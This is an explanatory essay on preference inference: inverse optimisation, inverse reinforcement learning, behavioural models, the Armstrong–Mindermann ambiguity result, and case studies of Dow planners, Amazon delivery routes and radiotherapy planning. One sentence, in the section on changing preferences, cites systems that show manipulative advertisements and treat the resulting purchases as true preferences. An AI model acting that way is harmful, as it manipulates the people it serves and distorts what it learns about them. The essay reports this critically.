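The driver with a λ of 0.3 belongs in the fourth row. If her λ were 1, she would belong in the second row. The observer would wrongly believe that she had considered C and rejected it, but this mistake would lead him to the correct conclusion that λ is at least 0.625, because she would have rejected C if she had known about it.

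In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the observer's list. Suppose the driver knows only route A and a 45-minute back road that the observer has never heard of. When she takes A, the observer assumes she turned down both toll roads and concludes that λ is at least 2.5, meaning that she values an hour of her time at no more than 24 euros. In one gridworld case, a simulated person had to choose between two terrible routes, and the robot inferred that she preferred long routes through lava.

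The mean regret of 2.059 is due to a few such disasters. The median was zero for every kind of error, but the largest regret was 24.7, and the standard error of the mean is about 1.3. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one further test, they gave the person a plausible bias by having her consider only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

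They suggest that an unsure observer should err towards a long list, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. It doesn't make cases like the driver's less likely, because a list that was too long caused that problem.

Pairwise comparisons largely avoid this failure, because both options are on the screen. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to decision logs, where the risk is probably greater. In inverse optimisation, the observer writes the constraints, and every constraint he forgets adds options that the person did not have. For example, he may forget that the driver's employer refuses to pay more than 5 euros. The price method from linear programming makes such errors easy to overlook, because nobody has to list the options. An observer who models the road with 30 forks assumes that the driver considered and rejected over a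 billion routes.

The observer can also notice constraints that are too tight more easily than ones that are too loose. If they are too tight, somebody will sooner or later make a decision that they forbid, and he will know that the model is wrong. Constraints that are too loose allow every decision, and some weights will often explain it. An easy check is to ask people which option they prefer. If an app shows the driver routes B and C side by side, she taps C, which contradicts all her trips. The observer then knows that there is something to explain, though he still has to find out why she chose differently.

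### Preferences or mistakes?

The driver who had never heard of route C chose well among the routes they knew. Preferences are harder to infer when people may also choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is never enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

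A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. In the most favourable case, the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so he can predict what she would do in any situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

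Without any restriction on the planner, every reward function can explain every policy. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Here are four explanations of a driver who takes route B:

- She wants a low cost, with a λ of 1, and picks the best route.
- She wants a high cost, with a λ of 1, and always picks the route that is worst by her own standards.
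- She wants nothing, and her habits fix what she does in every situation.
- She wants only to do whatever she in fact does, and succeeds.

The Boltzmann formula already allows the second explanation. It depends on the cost only through the product −β × cost, so reversing the signs of both β and the cost does not change its predictions. Researchers rule out this explanation by assuming that β is positive.

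When the behavioural model is correct, observing the driver on new roads can reduce the remaining ambiguity. It can't help here, because the four explanations predict the same behaviour on every road. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the pair, adds that no data can change the relative probability of two explanations with identical predictions. This doesn't affect traffic prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the driver, because the first two explanations call for opposite advice.

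When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy directly. The third and fourth explanations add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest possible. The second is barely more complex than the first, since it adds only two minus signs.

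Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a full account of someone's mistakes would have to record the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when someone asks differently, so the policy alone can't contain the answer. This is plausible, but their result doesn't depend on all of it, because even if the sensible explanation were fairly simple, its reverse would be about as simple. The result does depend on the programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but don't define "reasonable" precisely.

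They reply by adding assumptions about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these assumptions normative because no observation could establish them. People evidently share many of them, since we constantly interpret each other's behaviour and often agree. Every method of preference learning also relies on some normative assumptions. For example, assuming that a driver takes better routes more often than worse ones is enough to rule out the driver who wants high costs.

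Another reply is to model the biases that psychologists have found. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any such list depends on current knowledge and may leave out something important. They prefer a general principle called resource rationality, which says that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. The principle predicts where mistakes will occur, and it gives more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that it "may" avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered treating biases as the best use of limited computation, but they thought it extremely difficult in practice and doubted the premise that human goals resemble those of evolution.

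The observer could also look for evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be calling because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call is the same either way, but her reasoning is different, so someone who could inspect it might be able to tell which she wants. They would need to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is hard to work out from a brain.

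The theorem covers comparisons and decision logs as well as demonstrations, because answering a comparison question is also behaviour. A driver who preferred high costs but always chose the route he liked less would give the same answers as an ordinary driver. In practice, some kinds of data require an observer to assume more than others. For a comparison, he must assume that the judge understood the question and answered honestly. For a logged decision, he must assume that the person came close to solving an optimisation problem, possibly a hard one.

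### Which errors in the model do no harm?

No behavioural model is exactly right, so an observer needs to know how wrong a model can be and still be useful for inferring rewards. Skalse and Abate work this out for the standard models. The observer assumes a model f, but the real model is g, and each maps a reward function to a policy. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R such that f(R) = g(R*). The error is acceptable if every such R agrees with R*. Agreement can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

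| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always chooses optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

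The good news in the middle row is that the observer can still identify the best option. Suppose a driver with a λ of 1 takes B on 60% of mornings, A on 30% and C on 10%. C is better for her than A, so this isn't Boltzmann behaviour. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model, and puts no limits on how good or bad each route can be, will find that B is best. But he will wrongly rank A second, so if the city closes B, he will recommend A, which is 3 minutes worse for her than C. If she took A most often out of habit, he would get even the best route wrong.

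A wrong β is harmless only if the scale of the reward is free to vary, because the error then just rescales the inferred reward. In the driver example, the weight on minutes is fixed at 1, so an error in β changes the estimate of λ instead. The estimate from the 20 logged trips fell from 0.97 to 0.64 as the assumed β rose from 0.5 to 10. Estimating β from the same trips removes the problem, and gives a λ of 0.99 and a β of 0.45.

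None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in either can make the inferred reward very wrong. Suppose an observer knows that a driver assigns route B an average penalty of 24 and a clear trip a penalty of 20, and that one trip in ten runs into a jam. He infers that she assigns a jam a penalty of 60. If she actually believes that one trip in five runs into a jam, the correct penalty is 40, so he has inferred that a jam is 40 worse than a clear trip when she considers it only 20 worse.

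Assuming the wrong discount factor can mislead the observer in the same way. Suppose a commuter with a λ of 1 turns down a 90-euro pass that would save her 120 minutes next year. She discounts next year's benefits by a factor of 0.6, so the pass is worth only 72 minutes to her. If the observer assumes a factor of 0.95, he thinks she turned down 114 minutes and concludes that her λ is at least 1.27. Behavioural scientists have also found that people tend not to discount by a constant factor, in which case any constant the observer assumes would be wrong.

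Small errors in the recorded behaviour can also distort the inferred preferences, and a result from Skalse and Abate helps to explain why. If a behavioural model is continuous and ignores the scale of the reward, it must predict the same policy for every reward. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to scale, but as the scale shrinks towards zero, its predictions for all rewards approach each other, even for exactly opposite ones. If a driver takes her three routes on 34%, 33% and 33% of mornings, an error of one or two percentage points can change which route looks best. The risk is small for a driver with clear preferences. If she takes route B on 78.6% of mornings and route A on 3.9%, moving one percentage point from B to A changes A's inferred disadvantage from 6.0 minutes to 5.5.

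These theorems are about demonstrations. A model of how someone compares two finished trips on the same day needs no forecast or discount factor, as long as the screen shows everything that matters. A model of a logged decision has to include the driver's forecast, because she chose based on the travel times she expected. It needs a discount factor only if the costs and benefits come at different times, as with the pass.

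### Building the biases into the model

In 2016, Evans and colleagues analysed inverse reinforcement learning for people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently. Singh and colleagues did the same in 2018 for people with different attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance by learning the behavioural model from data in one step and the reward in another. They concluded that this approach faces serious practical difficulties.

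Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2021) compared many models from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan's team found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that making the model more accurate could reduce those errors. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, which don't guarantee that a more accurate model will lead to a more accurate reward.

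*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to comparisons. It starts from shortcuts that people reported using when they decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people cared whether a patient had any dependants but ignored how many. Others simply counted the features that favoured each patient, a shortcut called tallying.

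Suppose a driver treats tolls as some people treat dependants, so that any toll, whatever its size, bothers her as much as 12 extra minutes would. Her costs are then 30 for A, 32 for B and 27 for C. If an app asks her about each pair, she prefers C to A, A to B, and C to B. No λ fits these answers, because preferring A to B requires a λ of at least 2.5 and preferring C to B requires one of at most 0.625.

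The observer would not see the problem in a log of her choices. She takes C every morning, which is consistent with any λ up to 0.625. He finds out only when C closes and she takes A, although his model predicted B.

Cousins and colleagues use a two-stage model. In the first stage, a learned rule edits each feature, for example by replacing the amount of the toll with "some" or "none". How the rule edits one feature can also depend on the values of others. In the second stage, a fixed rule such as the Bradley-Terry formula combines the edited features into a choice. For this driver, the model fits all three answers if the nuisance of paying is worth between 10 and 15 minutes.

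Cousins and colleagues derive such models from a few axioms. One requires that the order of presentation makes no difference. Another requires that the probability of choosing A over C can be calculated from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. Tallying can violate the second axiom, because if three features rank the routes as the three drivers in Condorcet's paradox did, a driver who counts features gets the same cycle. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their axioms partly describe how people ought to choose.

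They tested the models on simulated data and on real decisions about kidneys, and report that they were at least as accurate as earlier models of pairwise choice. The models are also easier to understand than a neural network, which matters if patients want to know why a decision was made. But we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it has found a value or a mistake. Someone who treats one dependant and four dependants alike may be saving effort, or may believe that the number shouldn't matter. The answers would be the same in either case, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

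### Do choices show what people value?

All these methods assume that a stable ranking lies behind people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that often there isn't one, a problem that would remain even if a method modelled people's mistakes perfectly. In their view, people construct preferences when they need them, from reasons and values such as honesty or health. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then acts. The driver's λ summarises the result of the second stage on an ordinary trip to work. An observer who knows λ still doesn't know why she makes that trade-off, so he can't tell whether she would make the same one when driving to a hospital.

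Sometimes people can't weigh the values in a choice against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a rich country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. A driver who is exactly indifferent between A and B would choose B if it were discounted by 10 cents, but a small pay rise in one of the two countries would not be enough to decide her choice. A forced comparison, a demonstration or a log would still record a decision, and the usual models would treat it as a preference.

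People's preferences also change, and not always for good reasons. Somebody who could never afford tolls may stop wanting the fast road, and it will then seem from her trips that she never minded the slow one. Machines can cause such changes too. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and, when people buy the products, infer that the buyers really like them.

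Comparisons have an advantage here because the developer can choose the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare chatbots' answers are mostly judging which one is more helpful or follows the instructions better, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. With a well-chosen question, the developer can therefore ask what people endorse, whereas a log records only what they did. But the judges have none of their own money at stake, unlike the driver in the log.

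Preference inference is best defended in narrow settings where people are willing to trade one value against another. Its critics Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward function can be suitable in such settings, and they give travel planning as an example. In travel planning, an estimate of λ keeps its advantage over copied behaviour on new roads, and it can be useful even when it is slightly wrong. If an app estimates the driver's λ as 1 when it is really 0.3, it will recommend B instead of C. Following that recommendation would leave her 2.6 minutes worse off, but she is free to ignore it.

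A machine that gives advice may not need to separate preferences from mistakes either. Under Sakaue's bound for streams of decisions, its advice ends up about as good as people's own choices, even if they choose badly. But the bound assumes that each person has fixed weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that assumption for an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years.

They propose that such an assistant should instead meet society's standards for a good assistant, which include admitting what it doesn't know about the user and leaving hard choices to her. But they add that it would still have to learn each user's preferences to help. Inferring them would involve all the difficulties described here, but the assistant would treat the result as evidence about what the user wants rather than as a score to maximise.

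## What has been found with real people's decisions?

In a simulation, researchers can compare the weights they infer with the true ones. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so studies of real decisions need other checks. Researchers can predict decisions they kept out of the training data, ask people whether the inferred preferences are right, compare the resulting plans with an outside standard, or give people advice and see whether they follow it.

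### Production planners at Dow

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied planners at a plant run by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products on a single production unit, always in the same sequence, and the planners decide how long to spend making each one. Long runs build up stock that costs money to store, while short runs may leave the plant unable to fill an order.

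The forward problem covers 200 time periods. Its constraints track stocks, allow only one product at a time, and limit the length of each run and of each full cycle through the eight products. The researchers treated these constraints as known because they are physical limits and established business rules. They then interviewed one of the planners and listed seven things the planners might be trying to keep low: storage costs, stock below or above a target range at the start of a run, the same two at the end of a run, cycles of unusual length, and gaps in production.

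The study used 70 past plans. It inferred the weights from 50 of them by minimising the suboptimality loss, used the weights to predict the other 20, and repeated this for five random splits. The baseline minimised storage costs alone, since these were the only costs with a known price, and it predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. Adding the four stock targets improved the predictions, and adding cycle lengths and gaps improved them further.

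The researchers then derived 11 hypotheses from the inferred weights and the pattern of prediction errors, and presented them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine. The table shows some of the hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | The planner's answer |
|---|---|
| Planners don't directly consider storage costs | True |
| Too little stock is worse than too much | True |
| Stock at the end of a run matters more than at the start | False; if anything, the start matters more |
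| Planners carefully weigh gaps in production against stock targets | False; they almost never idle the plant on purpose |
| Planners care less about the later part of a plan | True, because they will revise it |
| Some products matter more than others | True |

Some of these answers are weak evidence for the method. A planner had named steady cycles and continuous production as goals before the researchers inferred anything, so it is unsurprising that a planner later confirmed both. The result on storage costs is stronger evidence. The researchers were surprised to infer a weight of zero, but the planner explained that planners never calculate these costs and instead manage stock by target ranges.

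The two wrong hypotheses show how the method can fail. The seven-cost model predicted better than the five-cost model, but both wrongly gave more weight to stock at the end of a run than at the start. The weights were in the right order only after the researchers let them differ between four parts of the planning period.

The error about gaps has a different cause. The past plans contain a few short gaps, and nobody told the researchers why. A very high penalty on gaps would make those plans far from optimal, so the method inferred a moderate one. Something outside the model may have stopped production, in which case the method treated the resulting gaps as a preference.

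The last hypothesis in the table raises a similar problem. The most detailed model gives each product its own weights, but Dow did not reveal whether the products the model ranks highest are the most important. Dixit and colleagues point out that a high weight on avoiding low stock could also come from forecasts that are regularly too low. A planner who expects demand to exceed the forecast will keep extra stock of a product even if she cares no more about it than about the others.

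Several planners wrote the plans, but the researchers treated them as one person. *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2018) gives an example in which pooling people this way reverses their inferred preferences. Everyone wants to keep two costs low, but half the people care mostly about one cost and half about the other. The average of their decisions is mediocre on both, and only zero weights can explain it. An observer who rules out zero weights by looking for the nearest decision on the edge of what is possible finds one where both costs are high, and concludes that people want both to be as high as possible. Forbidding negative weights prevents this reversal, but the pooled weights may still not match any individual planner's preferences.

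### Delivery drivers

In 2021 Amazon released thousands of its drivers' delivery routes and invited researchers to predict the order in which a driver would visit the stops. The drivers often don't take the shortest route. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) suggests that drivers also consider parking, narrow streets and slow traffic.

In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 6,112 of these routes for training and 3,072 for testing. Their forward problem is the travelling salesperson problem, which means visiting every delivery zone once at the lowest total cost. They inferred a cost for travelling between each pair of zones and looked for rules of thumb that drivers might follow. Each rule is a soft constraint. Obeying it earns a reward, whose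 size the method infers, but a driver can break it if the route saves enough elsewhere.

Amazon's zones have codes such as P-12.3C, and drivers tend to finish one group of zones with similar codes before starting the next. The researchers tried several ways of grouping the codes and kept two, one narrow and one broader. A third rule fitted the training routes very slightly better but made the test predictions worse.

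The table gives the score Amazon used, which measures how far a predicted route departs from the real one. A score of zero means the two match.

| Model | Score on test routes |
|---|---|
| Distances between zones only | 0.0633 |
| Two rules | 0.0573 |
| Inferred costs, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Two rules and inferred costs | 0.0533 |

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues had already done much better on the same challenge, with a score of 0.0302 that would have placed them second among the 48 finalists. They too combined inferred costs with penalties based on patterns in the drivers' behaviour, but they used a stricter loss. It requires the driver's route to beat each alternative by a margin, as in the maximum-margin method for demonstrations, so zero weights no longer fit perfectly. To find the strongest competitor to the driver's route, the algorithm adds 1 to the cost of every link the driver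 used, subtracts 1 from the cost of every other link, and solves an ordinary routing problem.

According to Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, the entries that used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) did poorly because they treated a route as a sequence of decisions. The state then has to record which stops remain, and with just 20 stops there are over a million possible combinations. IRL usually works better than inverse optimisation on large problems, but here inverse optimisation had the advantage because good solvers exist for the whole route.

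### Radiotherapy

*Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment* (2019) also uses inverse optimisation to infer a short list of goals for prostate cancer plans from historical treatments. Treatment planners usually choose these goals by trial and error.

Zhang, Ruschin and Chan (2026), in *Gamma knife knowledge‐based planning with isocenter selection*, applied the idea to the Gamma Knife, a machine that treats brain tumours with focused radiation. The decisions in their forward problem are where to aim the beams, at points called isocentres, and how long to keep each beam on. Its five goals are enough radiation in the tumour, not too much there, little just outside it, a steep fall in dose beyond that, and a short treatment.

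The study covered 20 patients. For each one, a neural network predicted a suitable dose from a scan, and inverse optimisation found the weights that made that dose as close to optimal as possible. A planning program then used the weights to design a treatment. The weights were therefore inferred from a network's prediction, not directly from a clinician's decision.

Zhang and colleagues compared their plans with those clinicians had made by hand for the same patients. One measure was conformity, which is 1 when the treated region matches the tumour exactly. With the same limit on isocentres as the clinical plans, the new plans averaged 0.657 and the clinical plans 0.662. Picking the best of three limits for each patient raised the average to 0.717, but treatment took 27 minutes instead of 24. Choosing the best plan afterwards favours the method, but a limit predicted beforehand from the tumour's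 volume and the prescribed dose did at least as well, averaging 0.729 with treatment times similar to the clinical ones.

It isn't clear how much the inferred weights contributed. Raising the limit from 60% to 140% of the clinical number of isocentres increased conformity from 0.579 to 0.715, so much of the gain probably came from the extra isocentres. The study did not test the same planning program with weights set by hand. None of the patients had a sensitive organ close to the tumour, so the study also left out one important trade-off.

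### Why good predictions are not enough

The radiotherapy study evaluated the quality of its plans. The two routing studies relied on predicting held-out decisions, and the Dow study combined prediction with an interview. Prediction is the easiest check because it needs no further contact with the people observed, but it can't show that the inferred preferences are right.

On ordinary mornings the driver takes route B whether her λ is 1 or 2, so both estimates predict her trips equally well. Suppose the city lowers the toll on route C from 12 euros to 8 to get her to switch. If λ is 1, she switches, because her cost is then 23 on C and 24 on B. If λ is 2, she stays on B, because her cost is 31 on C and 28 on B.

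Chan and colleagues distinguish between estimating people's preferences and designing prices or incentives that lead people to a desired decision. Design treats the preferences as known, so a city that uses the wrong estimate will set the wrong toll, even if that estimate predicted past trips well.

The two rules alone and the inferred costs alone predicted the delivery routes almost equally well. The rules describe a driver who works through groups of zones in blocks, while the costs describe one who responds only to the cost of each journey between zones. If Amazon changed the zone codes without changing the streets, the rule-based model would predict different routes and the cost-based model would not.

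Holani and colleagues found evidence against the second description by counting how often routes crossed from one group of zones to another. Routes predicted without the rules crossed between the broader groups 24–32% more often than the real ones, while those predicted with the rules crossed slightly less often. This is good reason to believe that drivers work in blocks, but we can't tell why from the routes. Drivers may find it less tiring, their vans may be loaded that way, or the company may expect it. Only the first is clearly the driver's preference.

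Predicting decisions well doesn't require a model of preferences. The winning entry in the Amazon challenge used no learned cost function. It looked up similar past routes, extracted constraints on the order of the stops, and searched for a short route that satisfied them.

Poor predictions are more informative, because they show that something is wrong with the model. In one of Holani and colleagues' simulations, a planner maximised total financial return but never made more than five products at any one factory. When the model included rules of this kind, it gave total return a weight of 48.8 and two irrelevant goals a weight of 1 each. Without these rules, all three weights were 1 and the predictions were poor. The analyst could tell from the errors that the model had left something out, but not what.

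A successful prediction is also stronger evidence when the test cases differ more from the training cases. Dixit and colleagues chose their 20 test plans at random from the same plant's records. Planners there regularly revise their plans, so if the 70 plans include successive revisions, a test plan may overlap with one in the training set. Predicting the plans for a year with unusual demand, or for another plant, would be a harder and more informative test.

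Interviews can reveal errors that predictions miss, as they did for stock at the start and end of a run. But one planner's views may not represent those of the others, and people may agree with an explanation that merely sounds sensible. The planner also said that they almost never idle the plant on purpose, yet the plans contain gaps. We can't tell from the interview whether these gaps had outside causes or whether planners tolerate idle time more than they think.

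None of the four studies gave people recommendations and recorded whether they followed them. This is the most important test of Lin and colleagues' method, which aims to give advice that people will accept. But people might follow the advice because their manager told them to, so the test would not prove that the inferred preferences were right.

### Were the people experts?

The people in all these studies were doing their own jobs, and the researchers regarded them as experts. Dixit and colleagues wanted to capture what planners had learned over many years. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues describe the Amazon drivers as experts whose knowledge is hard to write into a formula, and the Gamma Knife study used clinicians' plans as its standard. These studies provide little support for the idea that decision data remove the need for experts, because their reason for learning from past decisions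 is the expertise of the people who made them.

Researchers have also applied inverse optimisation to people without such expertise. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who used smart-card records to infer when commuters prefer to travel and how they perceive crowding. Dixit and colleagues list studies of electricity consumers and private investors. A commuter's trips can show how she feels about crowded trains even if she isn't skilled at planning them. Expertise matters more when the observer wants to learn the best way to run a plant or treat a tumour, because the quality of the advice then depends on the quality of the observed decisions.

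### Language models and assistants

Dixit and colleagues attribute their success with only 50 training plans to the constraints. Their model already contained everything the plant could and could not do, so they only had to learn the weights from the data. A written answer has no such list of constraints. If a user keeps a chatbot's draft of a letter, nobody knows which other letters she considered, and it would be absurd to treat her choice as the best of all possible letters. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) aims to learn unknown constraints from decisions, but that requires learning more from the data.

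An AI agent that schedules meetings, buys supplies or plans deliveries is in a better position because its calendar, budget or road map already defines the options, and the person it works for may have left a long record of similar decisions. An agent that took over the Dow planners' work could use the same constraints and start with weights inferred from their plans. It would also inherit the errors in those weights, such as a willingness to stop production that the planners say they don't have.

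Such agents would produce new decision data as people accepted, edited or rejected their proposals. To learn from these responses, a developer has to assume a choice set for each:

- When a user accepts a proposal, the alternatives include changing it, which takes effort.
- When she edits it, the safest assumption is that she prefers her version to the original. She may have stopped before it was as good as she could make it.
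- When she buys something, the alternatives are the products she noticed and could afford, which may be far fewer than the shop sells.

A developer who ignores the effort of changing a proposal will infer too much from acceptances and too little from overrides. Suppose an app proposes route B and the driver accepts. If changing the route were effortless, her λ would be between 0.625 and 2.5, as before. If changing it is as much trouble to her as 3 extra minutes, she would accept B even when another route was up to 3 minutes better, so λ could be anywhere from 0.25 to 3.25. If the app instead proposes A and she changes it to B, then B must be at least 3 minutes better than A, which narrows the range for λ to between 0.625 and 1.75.

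None of the four applications involves a language model or an assistant, so they don't show how well inverse optimisation would work for either. They also don't compare it with pairwise comparisons made by the same people. The Dow plant would be a good place to make that comparison, because the forward problem can generate as many feasible plans as the researchers need. They could show each planner pairs of plans that differ mainly in one respect, such as stock at the start and end of a run, and infer a second set of weights from the answers. They could then use both sets to predict the planners' next decisions, and ask the planners which set produced the better plans.
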